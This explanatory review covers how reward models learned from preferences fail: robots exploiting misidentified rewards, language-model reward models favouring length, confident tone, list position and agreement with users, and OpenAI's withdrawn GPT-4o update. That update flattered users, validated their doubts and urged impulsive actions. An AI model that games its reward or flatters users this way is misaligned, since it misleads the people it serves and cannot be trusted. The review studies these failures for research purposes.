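Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program generated 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, using the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward. The team varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model.

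Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. Choosing settings by sampler performance alone would therefore have selected those that produced the least reusable rewards.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons are responsible. In an example with 8 million steps, the sampler was good for most of the process, so nearly all the clips showed high-reward behaviour. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. A new agent starts by moving at random, and a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between good and slightly better running has little information about which clumsy movements are improvements. This is another case of limited coverage, here caused by the sampler's own success. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiment changed the sampler's training and the mix of clips at the same time. Adding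 clumsy clips to the 8-million-step data would be a more direct test.

In a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner, however, longer sampler training did no significant harm to relearners, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by a standard distance measure. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment the sampler either finds the best policy or fails completely, which leaves little room for gradual decline.

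### How the design of the reward model matters

In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues kept the data collection method the same and compared a single reward network with an ensemble of five. The environment was a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide, and the agent earned reward for staying in the "inside" half. Each member of the ensemble trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their outputs.

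Using an ensemble instead of a single network made little difference to the samplers but a large difference to the relearners. Over 20 runs, every relearner trained on the ensemble did at least as well as its sampler. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned close to nothing.

The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside half. A single network sometimes gave outside cells a very high reward for no reason, which McKinney and colleagues call a reward delusion. If this reward is higher than any reward inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to leave.

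A rough calculation shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose the outside half has 200 cells whose predicted rewards vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and a cell attracts the agent if its predicted reward is above 10. Each cell then has a 2.3% chance of attracting the agent, so the expected number of such cells is between four and five. If five networks make independent errors, averaging their predictions reduces the standard deviation to $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, and the expected number falls below 0.001. Real ensembles gain less than this because their members learn from overlapping data and tend to share some errors.

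Both environments have simple true rewards. McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause, and that using an ensemble or training the sampler less may not help in larger systems.

### Later tests of relearning

Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) froze learned rewards for simulated walking robots and trained new agents on them. For a two-legged walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the originals. For a four-legged robot, ordinary learned rewards gave worse, equal or better results depending on the number of comparisons.

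Metcalf and colleagues also tested a reward model that learned to predict what would happen after each action, using all of the agent's experience, not just the labelled clips. With 200 comparisons, new four-legged agents trained on this reward matched the original agents, and with more than 200 they did better. They also learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. So new agents trained on a learned reward don't always fail, and training the reward model on unlabelled experience may reduce such failures.

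Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, cite McKinney and colleagues' result as the reason for running a similar check. Their method uses preferences to learn a correction to a flawed, human-written reward function. Each round compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, so the data cover more than the current policy's behaviour. New agents trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring.

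Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained the new agents for longer than those used during repair. The pandemic policy improved, but the glucose policy got worse. They recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agents used during repair. This avoids the problem, but it also means the repaired reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

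## How can a reward model with high test accuracy produce a bad policy?

Test accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks behaviour similar to its training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be unlike anything in that data. Tien and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots, and the models ranked 93% to 98% of test pairs correctly. But policies trained on these learned rewards did much worse than policies trained on the true reward, and almost always failed at one task.

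Earlier evidence of causal confusion in preference learning was mostly anecdotal. At ICLR 2023, Tien and colleagues presented what they describe as the first systematic study of it. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low test error but yields a policy that does badly under the true reward. Causal confusion is one possible cause of reward misidentification. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion that happens during reward learning.

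### The causal diagram

Tien and colleagues draw the problem as a causal diagram. The causal features of a trajectory affect its true reward. The true rewards of two trajectories, along with the person's biases and mistakes, affect the label that records which one the person prefers. Nuisance variables don't affect the true reward, but the reward model receives them together with the causal features and can learn which inputs matter only from the labels.

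In a second version of the diagram, some of the causal features are missing from the reward model's input. Suppose people dislike it when a robot spills food, but the input contains no information about the floor. The reward model can then fit their choices only by using other features that correlate with spilling.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws a similar diagram for language models, with answer length and style as the nuisance variables.

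### Three robot tasks

In Reacher, a robot arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a true reward written as a formula. Reacher's is the simplest:

$$r = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The first term is the distance to the target and the second penalises large actions $a$.

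To produce preferences, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing its actions with random ones at rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A program then labelled the recording with the higher true reward in each pair as the better one. The largest dataset contains all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 recordings. The test set contains 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings.

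A small neural network learned the reward from these pairs, and a new policy was trained on that reward for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

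Low success could also mean that reinforcement learning had failed. To check this, the team used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the first scored 277 and the second 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked, because it found behaviour with a higher learned reward than good feeding. A longer search or a better algorithm would not be expected to return to good feeding. In the other two tasks, the learned reward also scored the worse policy higher.

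The same check gave a different result for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot from the relearning experiments. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward did badly, but it scored only 191 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816. The learned reward therefore ranked the two policies correctly, and reinforcement learning had failed to find the better behaviour. The HalfCheetah reward was clearly misidentified only with the smallest dataset, which had 780 pairs. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs.

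### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had learned to rank a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it also gave a slight bonus for angular velocity, which is not part of the true reward.

A small bonus for a feature can produce a bad policy if the policy can increase that feature far beyond its usual range. Suppose the learned reward adds 0.01 per step for each unit of angular velocity. If velocities in the recordings stay below 5, the bonus stays below 0.05 per step and rarely changes which recording ranks higher. But an arm spinning at 200 units would earn a bonus of 2 on every step. Tien and colleagues found this error by combining saliency maps with a record of how widely each input varied while the policy ran. The learned reward was only weakly sensitive to angular velocity, but angular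 velocity varied over a very large range.

In Feeding, let $d$ be how far the spoon still has to travel towards the mouth, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Ignoring the other directions and reward terms, the true reward is $-\lvert d \rvert$, but the reward model learned something closer to $-d$.

| Position of spoon | $d$ in cm | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
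| In front of the face | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Closer to the face | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the mouth | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The two functions agree whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, and the robot approached from the front in most recordings. The learned reward therefore correctly ranked successful feeding above spilled food, but it ranked moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head above both.

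The distance between spoon and mouth is a real cause of the reward, not a spurious feature, but the network used it in a way that was correct only for the positions it had usually received. This error is therefore misgeneralisation but not strictly causal confusion, although Tien and colleagues discuss both under the same heading.

The robot in Itch Scratching made both kinds of error. Its learned reward also used signed distance and gave extra points for moving two of the arm's joints. The policy kept the tool near the itch while turning the last part of the arm in circles.

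The way the team made the recordings helps explain why such rewards could do so well on the test. If each of the six noise levels supplied the same number of recordings, about 84% of the pairs compared recordings with different amounts of random movement. A reward model could get most of these right by using any feature that differs between skilled and clumsy movement. No recording came from a policy that deliberately spun the arm or aimed behind the head, so the test offered few chances to detect a reward for either behaviour.

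### Irrelevant inputs and larger networks

Tien and colleagues then tested what makes misidentification worse, starting with "distractor features", the inputs that have no effect on the true reward. Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs are distractors, including the joint angles and angular velocities. Removing distractors improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. Test accuracy also rose slightly, so the preferences did contain some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant.

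Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the main error there came from the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Removing distractors also requires the designer to know which inputs matter, which is part of the problem reward learning is supposed to solve.

Increasing the training data from 780 pairs to 7,140 and then 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but in Itch Scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. The larger datasets also contained more recordings, up to 324 compared with 40 in the smallest, so the improvement in Feeding may have come from a wider range of behaviour rather than from the number of comparisons.

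Larger networks steadily improved the policy only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same number of pairs, a moderately larger network seemed to help, but an even larger one did worse than the smallest. With 780 pairs, larger networks made the policies worse. A larger network can represent the correct reward more easily, but it can also represent more wrong rewards that fit the same data.

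### Label errors

Tien and colleagues imitated human mistakes by having the program choose between recordings with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The program sometimes picked the worse recording, mostly when the two rewards were close. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet the policies were worse than those trained on perfect labels. Distractors and label errors together did more damage than either alone.

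Adding more of these imperfect comparisons made the policies even worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed (2.7% in the medium dataset and 2.9% in the large one). This is surprising because the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the loss function assumes. Skalse and colleagues found that such errors help identify the reward, but only with unlimited data. Here, all the pairs came from a few hundred complete recordings, and each pair had one label rather than a measure of how often each option was chosen.

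In some of these experiments, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. EPIC, a numerical distance between reward functions, was also misleading when the team measured it on the training data. By this measure, the Feeding reward learned from imperfect labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels, but the order reversed when EPIC was measured on behaviour from the trained policies.

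### Hidden causes and the missing "scratched" feature

In the Feeding task, the robot normally cannot directly observe some of the things its reward depends on, such as how many pieces of food reached the mouth or fell on the floor. When the reward model lacked this information, the policy did much worse than when it could observe every causal feature. The robot moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Its reward model had put too much weight on one component of the distance to the mouth. It had also put some weight on a joint angle and two components of the action, which had nothing to do with the true reward.

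A policy trained directly on the true reward learned to feed the person despite having the same limited view. The hidden information was therefore needed to learn the reward from preferences, but not to do the task.

In the Itch Scratching task, the policy still failed after Tien and colleagues gave the reward model more data, a larger network, perfect labels and every causal feature, and removed the distractors. A movement counts as scratching only if the tool touches the skin close enough to the itch, the point of contact has moved far enough since the previous step, and the force stays below a limit. The reward model's inputs contained everything needed to check these conditions, including the tool's previous position and force.

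Performance improved dramatically when the team added a single input, "scratched", which indicated whether the conditions held. The network had evidently failed to build this feature from its parts. Saliency maps support that explanation because they show that the reward's response to each input stayed almost constant over time, whereas moving the tool should earn points only when it is touching the right place with the right force. The team suspects that the network learned a few inputs with a steady correlation more easily than a combination of inputs that matter only in certain situations.

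The experiment doesn't offer much of a remedy, since a designer who can program a "scratched" detector has nearly written the reward by hand. But it shows that a reward model can have all the relevant information and still not learn the right function.

### How far the policies moved from the data

If a policy scores well by leaving the training data, the distribution shift should be measurable. Tien and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the recordings from those the trained policy produced. If $p$ is the distribution of the recordings and $q$ that of the policy, an ideal classifier gives each example $x$ a probability $D(x)$ of coming from the recordings such that

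$$\log \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

They averaged this quantity over the recordings to estimate the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$. They then estimated the divergence of $q$ from $p$ in the same way and added the two results.

| Task and change | Shift before the change | Shift after it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, hiding some causal features | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Feeding, adding label errors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
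| Feeding, adding distractors | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Itch Scratching, removing "scratched" | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Itch Scratching, adding distractors | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Reacher (large dataset), adding label errors | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Most changes that harmed the policy also increased the shift, which fits the explanation that misidentified rewards lead policies away from the data. The exception for distractors in Feeding also fits, because they didn't cause the failure there. The small fall in Reacher is harder to explain. Very high shift values are imprecise, because a classifier that separates two groups almost perfectly has few overlapping examples from which to estimate their ratio. A large shift isn't always bad, since at least a fifth of the actions in most of the recordings were random and even an excellent policy would differ considerably from those recordings.

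### A penalty for leaving the data, and fresh comparisons

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for moving away from the data, but performance got worse. They multiplied the classifier's estimate of the shift by 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 and subtracted the result from the learned reward, and none of these settings helped. They had trained the classifier in advance and didn't update it, so it was a second learned function with its own errors, which the policy seems to have exploited too.

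In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) had more success by retraining the classifier alongside the policy. In one task, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and a flawed reward overweights the cost of the insulin. Without a penalty, the policy's true reward was about −599,000. A sensible starting policy earned −72,600, and the best version of the penalty raised the true reward to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward.

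These experiments differ in other ways, so retraining the classifier may not be the only reason for the better result. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the policy close to one that already behaved reasonably, whereas the recordings in the robot experiments were full of random actions. Most of the flawed rewards Laidlaw and colleagues tested were also written by hand, not learned from preferences. In their one test with a language model, the ordinary KL penalty used in RLHF worked as well. Training with that penalty raised the true reward, as measured by a larger reward model, from 16.4 for the starting model to 16.8, while training without a penalty reduced it to 9.2.

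In an appendix, Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and updated the reward model and then the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had very low test error, but the policy still performed poorly.

This conflicts with the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, in which new comparisons stopped agents from exploiting a loophole for long. It also seems at odds with Tien and colleagues' own suggestion that active data collection may reduce misidentification. New comparisons can correct a false score for spinning, but the policy may then learn another behaviour with a false score, and the experiment doesn't show how many rounds it would take to correct all such scores.

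### Does this carry over to large pretrained models?

The reward networks in the main comparison were very small, with 13 to 42 inputs, two hidden layers and roughly 10,000 to 14,000 adjustable weights. Three runs per condition are also too few to draw conclusions from small differences, but they are enough to take the gap between 1.3% and 97.0% seriously.

In the main comparison, a program generated the synthetic labels by applying the true reward without error, so human mistakes can't explain the failures. But people often disagree, and real labels are much less consistent than even the imperfect synthetic ones in the noise experiments. People might also give more useful information than the program did, for example by comparing short clips instead of complete trajectories, or by noticing something odd and changing the questions.

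Later work has extended the problem from lists of numbers to images. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a large box. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a reward model can fit the labels perfectly by using colour. The researchers tested this kind of confusion in a simulator. They trained on preferences in which colour and size went together, then swapped the colours. Their method, which also uses people's stated reasons, was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives under such shifts. The researchers had planted the colour cue, like the printed action in Pong, so the test shows that an image-based reward model can become confused but not how often this happens in ordinary data.

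Hwang and colleagues used a pretrained language model, T5, only to encode the task descriptions and reasons. The part of the reward model that processed the robot's behaviour had to learn from the preferences.

For language models, there is good evidence that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested over 100 reward models on picking the best of four answers. Their scores correlated closely with results in best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model selects one. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably. A reward model with a high score could still produce a much worse policy if it was built from a different family of language models than the policy. The policy may have written answers unlike those the reward model can judge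 well, but the result doesn't establish that the reward model relied on spurious features.

A reward model can also fail as a teacher without making any ranking errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, consider one that puts every answer in the right order but gives the answers a policy is likely to write almost identical scores. The policy then gets very little indication of which way to change. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

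$$\left(\text{average variance of the reward}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and some less accurate reward models trained better policies than more accurate ones.

Low reward variance is a different problem from misidentification, and the check that Tien and colleagues used on their robots can distinguish the two. If low variance is the problem, an accurate reward model still scores a good policy above the disappointing one, but training is slow to reach the good policy, whereas a misidentified reward scores the disappointing policy higher. Chatbot developers usually can't run this check because it requires a policy they already know to be good.

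Pretraining could improve or worsen the results. The success of the "scratched" input suggests that a reward model does much better when it starts with the right high-level features, and a large language model has probably learned many of these, such as whether an answer addresses the question. But it has also learned to represent length, tone and formatting, which gives the reward model many more potential distractors than the eight in Reacher. Researchers would have to train pretrained and randomly initialised reward models on the same preferences and compare the resulting policies to find out which effect is larger.

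## Which wrong cues do the reward models of language models follow?

Reward models for language models often score an answer partly by its length, its confident tone, its agreement with the user, or the position of the right option in a list. The effects vary in size and sometimes in direction. In one recent test, an older reward model scored long answers higher, while four newer ones scored them lower.

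### Length

Early users of RLHF noticed that language models wrote longer answers after training, but largely dismissed this as a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained reward models on three datasets: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters against each reward model. With the WebGPT reward model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

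One study separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards within each bin. If the answers had improved in other ways, rewards would have risen even among answers of similar length. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to get longer.

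Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length. An answer of that length earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. On WebGPT, a panel of AI judges preferred the answers of the policy trained on this formula to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. On RLCD, the formula did slightly better than the reward model, 64% to 63%.

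Even if the AI judges favour long answers, that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on the formula (141 tokens against 118). The formula also worked less well without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, rewarding length produced some useful content, which makes it hard to call length simply a wrong cue.

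### When is a cue spurious?

People may want a long answer because it contains more information, or a polite one because they like politeness. On WebGPT, reward and length had a correlation of 0.72, but this would not be a flaw if the longer answers were also better. To show that a cue is spurious, researchers have to change it while keeping the answer's other qualities fixed, then check whether the reward changes in a way people would not endorse.

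Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a method for the first part. They define the effect of an attribute, such as positive sentiment, as

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is an answer with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ is the same answer without it. Real datasets rarely contain such pairs, so the team asked a language model to rewrite each answer and change only the attribute. But language models also correct typos and tidy the formatting when they rewrite.

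Suppose a reward model gives a positive film review 0.5 points more than a negative one, and a review without typos 1 point more than one with typos. If rewriting a negative review with typos as a positive one also removes the typos, the score rises by 1.5, three times the true effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the positive review back into a negative one and compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so their scores differ by 0.5.

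This estimate is provably right on average if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. These conditions are plausible for typos and sentiment but harder to meet for length, because the words that lengthen an answer also change its content.

Even a perfect estimate only measures what the reward model responds to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, added the second part of the test by showing the same pairs to people. They used double rewriting to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers, with 100 questions for each cue. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models that other developers had built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models.

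The reward models favoured answers formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs, the strongest preference that Bharadwaj and colleagues highlight. People mostly seem to have wanted the lists too, since the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. But with jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

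The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Answers with technical terms may have been more informative on average. In the controlled pairs, where jargon added nothing, people no longer favoured it, but the reward models did. Across all five cues, having more of a cue correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Because all four models were trained on the same dataset, these results may partly reflect its flaws.

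### Newer models that penalise length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested five reward models for several cues. Three are from the Skywork series, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length used school maths problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. Each problem had a wrong solution (about 184 words on average), a correct one (about 171) and a wordy rewrite of the correct one (about 477). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

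| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct solution when that one was much longer. The four newer models did worse with long correct solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A correct solution should score higher than a wrong one even if it is wordy, though a reader might reasonably prefer the short solution to a 477-word one.

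The overcorrection may not extend much beyond maths. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. That comparison doesn't hold quality fixed, so the longer answers may have been better. The maths test comes closer to holding quality fixed, but it used only one rewrite, so anything else the rewriter changed could also have affected the scores.

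### Confident tone and position

To test whether tone affects reward models' scores, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions. They argue that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Hedging makes a correct answer slightly less useful but a wrong one less misleading.

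All five models penalised hedging too heavily. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The Skywork Llama model, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time in maths. When both answers were wrong, it favoured the hedged one in fewer than 1% of maths questions. However, the Allen Institute model favoured hedged wrong answers in one of the four datasets.

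Training on such scores would reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it was right. These results are consistent with Casper and colleagues' explanation of why reward models favour a confident tone. But people may simply like directness, and Fein and colleagues didn't collect human judgements on the same pairs.

Position is more clearly a spurious cue, because moving the correct option within a list leaves the content unchanged. Four of the models did better when the correct option came first than when it came last, while the older model favoured the last option. The effect varied greatly by subject. For the Skywork Llama model, the gap between the first and last positions was 24 points in maths but zero on BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks.

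### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy includes both flattery and agreement with a user's mistakes. In the flattery test, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the flattering version in about half of pairs. The reward models chose it about as often, but they disagreed with people on many individual pairs. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it in 75% to 85% of pairs.

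To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to factual questions and checked whether the reward model scored that answer higher. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, because deferring to the user might be sensible on the others.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
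|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The Allen Institute model comes closest to plain sycophancy, because it almost always followed correct suggestions and followed more than half of the wrong ones. The older model's results are harder to interpret, because it rejected 40% of correct suggestions even though it had answered all of these questions correctly without help. The change of prompt itself seems to have affected its scores, so not all of its 63% can be due to agreement.

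### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release because the updated model was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

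The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a plain one, and the ratings score it 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the total is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 1.5 = -0.5$, and training discourages flattery. With the same scores but equal weights, the total is +0.25, and training encourages it.

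The cause of the episode looks more like feedback that measured the wrong thing than like misgeneralisation. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. They should have disliked it if the reward had been a poor guide to what users would rate highly. A reward model could predict every thumbs-up correctly and still encourage flattery, because the rating records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, not whether it was good for them. OpenAI gave a similar diagnosis in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

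Misgeneralisation may still have contributed. If most ratings came from everyday conversations in which warmth was harmless, the reward model could have learned to favour warmth towards angry or distressed people too. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could show angry or distressed users flattering and plain versions of the same advice, then compare their choices with the reward scores. OpenAI's account doesn't include such data, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment.

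OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its release process. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the model because the other results were good.

### Can one direction explain a bias?

Fein and colleagues argue that some biases are too entangled with useful information to be described as a reward model picking up a simple linear correlation between a cue and preference, which is a common view of these failures. They cite Ng and colleagues as an example of this view. That is somewhat unfair, since Ng and colleagues' theory lets text depend on its hidden causes in non-linear ways.

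They tested this by trying to remove each bias. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, before computing the score. For length, the team averaged $h$ over long correct solutions and over short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They scaled this direction to length 1, called it $p$, and subtracted its contribution from every answer:

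$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the direction completely. The method needs no retraining, and the length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction worked well for length in the maths test. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on short ones. The older model's accuracy on long solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is also a success because its high score had come from length alone. For position, the correction helped only some models.

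The correction reduced the average penalty for hedging to almost zero, but it also made the Skywork Llama model less likely to prefer direct correct answers in maths. When the model could identify the correct answer, it had scored direct correct answers above hedged ones almost every time. After the correction it did so only 60% of the time, although the direct answer should still score higher under Fein and colleagues' own ranking.

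The method failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user. In the Skywork Qwen 8B model, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the Allen Institute model, the method increased agreement with wrong suggestions in maths. Agreeing is useful when the user is right, so a correction that suppresses all agreement also removes good judgements.

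Fein and colleagues therefore call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases, and agreement and writing style high-complexity ones. As a check, they trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from $h$, removed the direction it had found, and trained another. For length in the Allen Institute model, the first classifier scored 0.996 and the second 0.509, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No linear classifier could reliably distinguish agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong.

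That comparison is uneven because telling right users from wrong ones requires the correct answer to the question, which isn't needed to tell long solutions from short ones. Writing style doesn't fit the division neatly either, because its classifier's performance also fell almost to chance in four of the five models after a single direction was removed. The failed correction is better evidence than the classifiers that sycophancy is hard to remove.

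### Familiar style and inherited values

Fein and colleagues also examined whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probable the text was under one language model than under a panel of others. This measure correlated weakly with reward, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of the Chinese open model Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

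This is weaker evidence than the length and position tests because answer quality was not held fixed. Text that resembles Qwen's may be better on average.

Reward models can also associate reward with particular concepts or groups of people. Ng and colleagues distinguish concept bias, where superficial cues such as certain keywords affect the score, from discrimination bias, where the model amplifies social prejudice in the annotations. Some associations come from the language model that developers build the reward model from, so they are present before the reward model learns from any preferences.

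In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to forms of "Love" and a Llama-based one to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

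The new study used 54 versions of the questions and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, ability) or communion (love, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

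Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, even before any instruction training. They also worked out which reward would turn Gemma into Llama if Llama were the result of RLHF applied to Gemma. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, that reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

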